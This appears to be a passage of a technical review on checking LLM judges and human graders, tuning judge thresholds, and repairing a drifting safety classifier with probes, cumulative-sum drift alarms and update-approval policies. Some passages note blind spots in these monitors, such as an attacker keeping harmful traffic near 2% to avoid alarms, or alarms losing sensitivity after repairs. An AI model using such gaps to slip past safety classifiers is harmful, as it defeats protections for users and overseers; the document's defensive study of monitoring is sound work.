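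The results are weaker evidence for any particular step because guidelines, judge versions, reviewer training and audit samples all changed during the study. Meta did not compare the process with a version that lacked a step such as blind first labels or a renewed reference set. The evidence for hiding the judge's verdict comes mainly from other research, such as the pathology experiment in which experts abandoned right answers after bad advice. Luo and Gao also did not measure how much the judge's reasoning sways the reviewers who settle disagreements.

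The evidence for the alarms is only anecdotal. After two investigations, reviewers' recall rose from 0.58 to 0.80 on one product and from 0.24 to 0.81 on another. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, because an alarm goes off when a measurement is unusually low, and the next measurement is often closer to normal.

Accuracy was mostly flat over the ten weeks after the main period of continuous measurement, and the judge lost about two-fifths of its earlier gain in detecting missing information. After that, the reviewers' labels matched the audit labels on every measure. Luo and Gao rightly call the reviewers' accuracy at that point "unmeasurable rather than perfect", because an audit whose labels always match the reviewers' may no longer be independent of them.

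### When judge and grader are both wrong

In the second step of Meta's process, if the judge and the reviewer give the same wrong label, that label becomes final and is not corrected.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations contain a failure, and the judge and the reviewer each miss 30 of them. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss about 9 failures and disagree on 42. If a second reviewer settles those disagreements without error, 91 failures get the right label. If the judge and the first reviewer miss the same 30, they never disagree about a failure and only 70 get the right label, so the company sees fewer disagreements even though its labels are worse.

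The judge and the reviewers are likely to make the same mistakes because they follow the same guidelines. If a guideline wrongly permits something, both will pass it. Hidden test items can catch a careless reviewer, but not an error that the reference set also contains. The surest check is to have someone independent examine a random sample of the conversations on which the judge and the reviewer agreed.

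A different model can sometimes help as well. Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask Jev*, tested Jev on 44 benchmarks for failures such as deception and sycophancy. They examined cases where Jev confidently disagreed with a benchmark's labels and found defects in three benchmarks that changed the labels. But models can share mistakes. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, cite a study in which three other inexpensive judges repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors.

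### How far 0.5 can be from the best threshold

Even with good labels, a judge can do badly because of its threshold. Decision models generally come with a default of 0.5. Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, give an extreme example of a model that scores every failure 0.40 and every good conversation 0.10. This model misses every failure at a threshold of 0.5 but classifies every conversation correctly at 0.3.

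One test compared six decision models on 100 graded conversations from an apartment-leasing chatbot. The target for an automatic alert was precision and recall of at least 80%, which three of the models could reach at some threshold. Two of the models that fell short, Liquid's d1 and Cloudflare's Clef Flash, gained more from tuning than those three did, so comparing the models at the default setting would have overstated the gap between them.

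The best threshold can also be above 0.5. In *Towards Cost-Efficient Video Dataset Construction with Large Language Models* (2026), four models used only metadata to decide which of 1,047 videos to keep for a dataset. The researchers tuned the threshold for each model.

| Model | Precision at 0.5 | Precision, tuned | Recall at 0.5 | Recall, tuned | F1 at 0.5 | F1, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
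| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 29% | 94% | 60% | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20% | 29% | 84% | 53% | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 4 | 23% | 26% | 96% | 86% | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 30% | 35% | 85% | 57% | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Tuning modestly raised Claude Sonnet's F1, but the model then missed a third of the relevant videos it had found before. Qwen's recall fell by 29 points with no gain in F1. If people were checking every selected video, the default would probably have been the better choice for both models.

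Microsoft's own judge scores how likely a reply is to pass, so a higher threshold catches more failures. Its default threshold is 0.75, which is stricter than 0.5. *Microsoft-Decision-1 as a judge in Foundry Evaluations* (Kim and Qardahji, 2026) reports that the judge caught 78% of failing replies and passed 70% of good ones at 0.75, compared with 69% and 79% at 0.5. For 1,000 replies with 100 failures, the stricter setting would catch 9 more failures and wrongly fail 81 more good replies.

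Verdicts within 0.15 of Microsoft's default threshold were right only 51% of the time, and even very high scores can be misleading. *Beyond Ranking* (Lin, 2026) used Jev to score how relevant documents were to a search, and human assessors judged only 66% of those scoring above 0.9 to be relevant. A two-parameter formula for converting scores to probabilities, fitted to 2,257 labelled examples, removed much of this overconfidence and still worked on a later test collection. The word-matching filters at TREC needed the same kind of conversion.

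### How many labels tuning takes

A few labels can correct a badly placed threshold. Guo and colleagues recommend fitting the threshold on ten labelled items. Doing so raised F1 where Jev had flagged too few items at a threshold of 0.5, but lowered F1 by 0.025 on benchmarks whose labels were known to be reliable.

*When to Call an LLM* (2026) studied a system that recognises emotions in conversations and passes uncertain cases to a language model. In simulations with 200 labelled examples, the chosen threshold came within 0.3 to 0.6 points of the best possible F1 on average. But in 12% to 24% of simulations, at least one of the two parts used alone did as well as or better than the combined system, which was meant to beat both.

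Choosing the threshold more cautiously can reduce the risk of losing accuracy. Li and colleagues accepted Jev's verdict when its confidence was above a threshold and otherwise used GPT-6, a much more expensive judge. With about 100 labels, picking the threshold that looked best carried a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. They cut the risk to about 5% by choosing a threshold only if its accuracy was still good enough at the low end of the margin for sampling error. In a live test on 570 new cases, the combination matched GPT-6's accuracy, but it sent 74% of the cases to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the cost.

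The number of failures among the labels matters as much as the total number of labels. If 100 graded conversations include 10 failures and the judge catches 8, its estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 94%. Grading only the conversations the judge flags would add failures quickly but leave recall unknown.

Husain and Saha recommend choosing the threshold on four-fifths of the labelled conversations, testing it on the rest, and repeating this until every conversation has been used for testing. The operator can do this with the judge's saved scores, without running the judge again.

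## A safety classifier monitored for drift and repaired

Many products built on language models use a safety classifier, which reads each request together with the model's reply and labels the pair safe or unsafe. The product blocks pairs labeled unsafe. The classifier affects every exchange, unlike a judge that checks a sample of conversations and affects users only indirectly. The classifier's developer decided what counts as unsafe, but the company using it may have different rules. The requests also change over time.

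*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) addresses both problems by adding a small model that estimates how likely each verdict is to be wrong under the company's own policy. It uses the estimates to reverse individual verdicts and detect drift in the data.

### Reversing a verdict

1. The classifier labels a request and reply as safe or unsafe.
2. A probe, a simple model with a few thousand weights, reads the classifier's internal state, the numbers it has computed just before its verdict. The probe estimates the probability that the verdict agrees with the company's written policy.
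3. If the estimate is below 50%, the system reverses the verdict.

This can work because the classifiers in the study are language models fine-tuned, or trained further, to judge safety. Sandoval and Topcu think such a model still represents much of what it learned earlier, including details that don't affect its verdict. A probe can learn to use these details from examples labelled under the new policy.

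A "safe" verdict can be wrong only if the classifier missed a violation, and an "unsafe" verdict only if it blocked something harmless. A single estimate for both can be badly wrong for the less common verdict. Suppose one probe gives 1,000 items the same raw score. The classifier labelled 900 of them safe, and 95% of those verdicts are right. It labelled the other 100 unsafe, and only 45% of those are right. The share of right verdicts among all 1,000 is

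$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.45 = 0.90.$$

An accuracy estimate of 90% is close for the safe verdicts but twice the true figure for the unsafe ones, so the system reverses none of the unsafe verdicts. With a separate estimate of 45% for those, it would reverse all 100, correcting 55 wrong verdicts and making 45 correct ones wrong.

Separate probes can also rely on different features. For example, a polite offer to help might signal a missed violation, and a violent word in a harmless question might signal a wrongful block. In the experiments, this ability to use different features mattered more than the problem with the single estimate. Separate probes did better than a shared one in all 60 paired comparisons, with average gains of 0.8 to 5.3 percentage points. Also converting their scores to probabilities separately changed the averages by less than 0.03 points.

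Sandoval and Topcu tested three freely available classifiers on two sets of requests and replies:

| Classifier and dataset | Verdicts that matched the policy | Missed violations caught | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
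| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

Agreement with the policy rose in all six cases, but over-blocking also rose in three of them. Beaver's largest gain came with almost five times as many harmless items blocked.

Lowering the threshold on the classifier's own score would probably have recovered far fewer violations, because the classifier had confidently scored many of the missed ones as safe. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a probe that used only this score caught 22% of the violations that Llama Guard had missed, while the probe that used Llama Guard's internal state caught 70%. But a company can't read the internal state of a classifier it reaches only through another firm's online service.

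The probes can also enforce a rule that the classifier never learned. The policy in the study counted an offer to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if the reply contained nothing harmful. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the recall of Llama Guard and Beaver was about 12 points lower for this rule than for the rules they were trained on. The probes reduced the gap to less than two points.

These results depend on labels from GPT-5 Nano, a language model that applied the written policy. It agreed with human labels on 92% of items in PKU-SafeRLHF and 93% in WildGuardMix. When Sandoval and Topcu scored the results against the human labels, agreement rose in four of the six cases and fell in two. WildGuard's agreement on WildGuardMix dropped from 98.7% to 95.7%. WildGuard had trained on some of these items, which probably made its starting figure too high. The drop also makes sense because probes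 learn the labeller's mistakes along with its policy. If a classifier already agrees with people more often than the labeller does, correcting it towards the labeller can make it worse.

### Adding up evidence of drift

Once trained, the probes need no labels to estimate whether a verdict is wrong, so a company can monitor their estimates on all its traffic. The share of items the classifier blocks is less useful to monitor, because a harmful item it misses counts as ordinary passed traffic. Sandoval and Topcu instead count the safe and unsafe verdicts separately, recording how many of each have an estimated chance of being right below 50% and how many below 95%.

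Each count feeds a cumulative sum test, which accumulates small signs of a change until there are enough to raise an alarm. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, describe the method for hospitals, where the events it counts are complications and other failures. Here an event is a doubtful verdict. After each item, the sum becomes

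$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + W_t),$$

where

$$W_t = \begin{cases} \log\dfrac{c_A}{c_0} & \text{if the verdict is doubtful} \\[2ex] \log\dfrac{1-c_A}{1-c_0} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $c_0$ is the normal share of doubtful verdicts and $c_A$ is the higher share that the test should detect. Suppose these are 5% and 10%. Each doubtful verdict then adds 0.693 to the sum, and each other verdict subtracts 0.054, as long as the sum stays above zero. With an alarm limit of 4, the test would behave roughly as follows:

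| Share of doubtful verdicts | Average change per 100 items | Typical time to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.7 | Rare false alarms |
| 7% | −0.2 | Irregular and often long |
| 10% | +2.1 | About 200 items |
| 20% | +9.5 | About 40 items |

The sum never falls below zero. *Debate*, a discussion of ways to monitor surgeons, explains that this lets the test detect a decline quickly even after a run of good results. Without that floor, 1,000 normal items would bring the sum in the example down to about −17, and getting back to zero would take about 800 items at the 10% rate.

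To set the alarm limit, Hubig and colleagues simulated many sequences without drift and recorded the highest sum in each. If false alarms are acceptable in 5% of sequences, the limit is the 95th percentile of these peaks. They also found that tests for small hospitals usually failed to detect a real decline within a year because there were too few patients. A product with few users would have the same problem.

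Sandoval and Topcu set their limits in a similar way, using 2,000 items without drift to simulate streams of 19,000. They allowed false alarms in up to 30% of cases, and in the test, 14 of 90 streams without drift (16%) had alarms. If a product handled 19,000 exchanges a day, that rate would mean about one false alarm a week. Each alarm leads to at least 600 new labels, so false alarms could be expensive. The 90 streams came from variations of one dataset, so the rate in real traffic could be quite different.

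### Ten new kinds of harm

To test the alarm, Sandoval and Topcu ran Llama Guard on WildGuardMix and excluded ten categories of harm, such as fraud and disinformation, from the probes' training. Each run began with 2,000 ordinary items. The share of items from one excluded category then rose steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000.

The alarm went off in all 100 runs, ten for each category, when the new category made up a median of 11.5% of traffic. Medians for individual categories ranged from 6.3% to 15.8%. At the overall median, about 7,300 items had arrived since the increase began, including about 420 from the new category. These are good results, but the drift in these runs was designed to keep growing. An attacker who stayed at 2% of traffic might never set off the alarm, and real users could change their behaviour in several ways at once.

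A simpler monitor, which compared the classifier's recent scores with its earlier ones, also detected the new category in every run. It needed a slightly larger share of traffic, a median of 13.4%, but had no false alarms in the 90 streams without drift. A company for which labels are expensive might reasonably prefer this monitor, but would still need the probes to repair the classifier after an alarm.

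### Changes that set off no alarm

As with fraud monitoring without labels, the alarm can miss a change in the right answers when the items look the same, for example if a harmless phrase becomes an insult. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* tested this type of change on records of 1.37 million loans. When only the outcomes changed, all four of its monitors stayed at exactly zero because none of them used the outcomes.

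More unlabelled data would not solve this problem, because the same data can be consistent with different error rates. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that no method can estimate a model's accuracy after a shift without labels or assumptions about the type of shift. A company therefore needs some labels even when no alarm has gone off, for example from a small random audit every week.

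In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) found that monitors for specific harms detected changes that a measure of overall changes in wording missed. After an alarm, their system retrains the moderation model on recent examples that the model probably got wrong or was unsure about. Retraining raised recall from 71% to 85% on a dataset of deliberately difficult hate speech. But one of the monitors counted toxic comments that the model had missed, which required true labels. In live moderation, those labels might arrive late or not at all.

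An alarm can also become less sensitive after a repair. In a further experiment, Sandoval and Topcu introduced new categories one at a time and, after each accepted repair, treated the latest mix of traffic as normal. Two of the five sequences ended when a new category caused no alarm. In one of these, more than half of the "normal" traffic came from earlier attacks. Without an alarm, the researchers got no new labels, so they could not tell whether the new category was doing any harm.

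### Repairing the probes

An alarm shows that the traffic has changed but not what the right verdicts are, so the repair begins with new labels:

1. Label 300 fresh items drawn from the current mix of traffic, and use them to refit the probes. The classifier itself does not change.
2. Test the refitted system on another 300 labelled items that played no part in the refitting.
3. Accept it if recall is at most 5 percentage points below its level before the drift, and over-blocking at most 5 points above.
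4. If it fails, label 300 more items for refitting and try again, up to four times in all. After that, fine-tune the classifier.

Sandoval and Topcu tried this on 100 episodes of drift, ten for each category, again with Llama Guard on WildGuardMix. The repaired system passed in 79 episodes, 64 of them on the first attempt. Repair took a median of 600 labels, including the 300 for the test, and a maximum of 1,500. When the researchers used as many labels as the data allowed, the system passed in 87 episodes. It never passed in the other 13, even with 1,817 to 3,720 labels for refitting.

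On the test items, the new probes had higher recall than the old ones in 44 of the 79 episodes, the same recall in 27 and lower recall in eight. The median gain was 1.4 points. The test allows a loss of 5 points, so some of the old probes may have been good enough to pass without repair, and refitting didn't necessarily fix a serious problem in every episode.

The test is also too small to measure a 5-point difference reliably. A set of 300 items contained only about 50 violations, so the recall estimates had a standard error of 3 to 7 points. If a repaired system's true recall were 8 points below its earlier level, it should fail by 3 points, but with a standard error of 6 points it would still pass about 30% of the time.

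A system that should pass can fail for the same reason. This happened in the one episode where Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned the classifier. Refitting with all 3,720 available labels had not raised recall on the new category, disinformation. They then fine-tuned the classifier on 480 labelled items, repeated this five times with different random settings, and compared four systems on a larger set of 2,820 items. To pass, a system needed a recall of at least 76.1% and could block at most 6.9% of harmless items.

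| System | Recall | Harmless items blocked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 76.4% | 4.7% | Passed |
| Original classifier and refitted probes | 78.4% | 3.3% | Passed |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 80.3–85.2% | 6.5–8.5% | Failed in four of five runs |
| Fine-tuned classifier and refitted probes | 79.2% | 3.3% | Passed in all five runs |

After fine-tuning, the classifier caught more violations but blocked too many harmless items until the researchers added refitted probes. More surprisingly, the original classifier passed both with and without the probes. On a separate set of 300 items, the original classifier with refitted probes had failed because it caught 35 of 47 violations and needed 36. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that the episode doesn't show that fine-tuning was necessary. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take more than 400 labelled violations, but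 a company might find that cheaper than unnecessary fine-tuning.

According to *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, retraining a model only on recent data can also overwrite earlier knowledge, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The fine-tuned versions here showed little sign of it. On 1,290 older items, each version got four to eight wrong that had been right before, and corrected three to eight others.

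### Small losses that add up

A tolerance of 5 points may be sensible for one repair but not for a series. When Sandoval and Topcu introduced several categories in a row, each accepted system's test result became the standard for the next. Their longest sequence had four accepted repairs, so recall could have fallen by 20 points without a failed test, although they do not report that it did.

Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time, and a company accepts any update that is at most one percentage point less accurate than the current version. After ten updates, accuracy could fall to 80%. If every update had to stay within one point of the original version, accuracy could not fall below 89%, assuming the tests measured it correctly.

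Researchers first described this problem in drug trials, some of which aim to show only that a new drug is not much worse than the standard one. In *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, Beryl and Vach (2011) define bio-creep as the gradual loss of effectiveness when a slightly worse treatment becomes the standard for the next trial. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) argue that the risk is greater for software because it is so easy to update. At the time, the FDA was first considering approving updates in advance, which it now allows.

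They simulated a diagnostic model and measured its sensitivity, another name for recall, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly left unflagged. An update was acceptable if neither measure was more than 5 points worse and at least one was better. They compared six policies:

- Never update the model.
- Approve every update.
- Test each update against the latest approved version.
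- Test each update against the first version.
- Test each update against every version approved so far, while limiting the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 rounds to 0.2.
- Do the same, but allow more approvals after an update that proves better than earlier versions.

In one simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the two measures taking turns. Each update looked like a reasonable trade, but every pair of updates made both measures worse. In another, the proposed models improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. In a third, each proposal was 4 points better on both measures than the version in use. The table gives the model's sensitivity:

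| Policy | Declining updates, at the end | Updates that rise and fall, at the end | Large improvements, average over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | No useful predictions | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Test against the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Test against the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Test against all approved versions | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
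| The same, with more approvals after proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

When successive updates were getting worse, testing each one against the latest version allowed a loss of about 7 points of sensitivity, compared with about one point when testing against the first version. But the first version was a poor standard once the models had improved. Its sensitivity was about 70%, so after the model had reached 80%, an update that lowered it to 75% still looked like an improvement. Testing against every approved version prevented both kinds of loss.

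The stricter policies were slower to approve good updates, which lowered average sensitivity by about 2 points when large improvements arrived every round. That loss seems acceptable for a system where a decline could be dangerous. A company whose updates are nearly always large improvements might decide otherwise.

### Luck over many updates

Even with a fixed standard, a bad update will eventually pass by luck if a company tests enough of them. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, calculate this risk for AI systems that analyse data and keep changing. If each bad version has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is

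$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%.$$

Reusing test items adds another risk, since developers may adapt the system to those items without improving it on others. In Sandoval and Topcu's repair process, up to four attempts in an episode use the same 300 test items.

Sun and colleagues propose testing each version on new data against a fixed limit on errors. The test gets stricter with each update, because the allowed chance of wrongly passing update number $r$ is proportional to $1/r^2$. The first update gets about 61% of the total allowance, the second 15% and the tenth 0.6%. The shares never add up to more than the total, however many updates there are.

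Sun and colleagues give two examples, an AI system that decided whether two drug products were equivalent and one that decided whether to launch a new app feature. The target was a false positive rate of at most 5%. Without any checks, the rates reached 9.8% and 18.3%, but with the new method they stayed at or below 4.5%. The researchers could simulate as many cases with known answers as they needed, but a company with a safety classifier would have to pay for new labels at every test, and for more labels as the tests became stricter.

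Updates that look only slightly better also need care. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, studied what happens when developers accept any update that improves a validation score. Across five collections of datasets and tasks, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better on new data. This share was 38% to 64% among updates that appeared to gain half a point or less, compared with at most 4% among those that appeared to gain more than two points.

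Sunaryono chose each update on one part of the data, judged it on another, and required a gain clearly larger than chance would explain. This reduced the share of false improvements to at most 1.7%. Such a rule also makes bio-creep unlikely, since every accepted version has to be better than the last. It would not suit an urgent repair after drift, where the aim may only be to restore the previous level of performance.

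### When the reference is out of date

The strongest objection to a fixed reference is that the world changes. Feng and colleagues ran a simulation in which different models were better at different times. Even the policy of testing against every approved version did badly, because poor updates looked good when tested. At the end, the model's sensitivity was 63%, compared with 77% for a model that was never updated. Averaged over the whole period, the figures were 69% and 71%. Feng and colleagues recommend using their policies only where the ranking of models is fairly stable, and suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years.

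A company can avoid part of the problem by keeping an old version of a model as its reference and running the old and new versions on the same fresh, labelled items. It doesn't need to keep the old test items. Sandoval and Topcu's test instead compares the new system's recall with a figure recorded before the drift, so a useful repair may fail if the new traffic is harder to classify, and a worse system may pass if it is easier. They also ran the old probes on the new test items, but didn't use the result to decide whether to accept a repair.

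This solution doesn't help if today's best version becomes the worst next month. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes a policy that uses the results of earlier approvals to learn how readily to approve new updates. The policy can also withhold a prediction for a fixed penalty, much as a safety classifier could send a case to a person. It approves good updates quickly when the data are stable, but approves updates more cautiously and withholds more predictions when performance often drops.

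Feng proves that the average loss stays below the loss from withholding every prediction, plus a small margin. The guarantee holds only if, in every period, the change in the data is limited and the operator gets correct labels for a new random sample.
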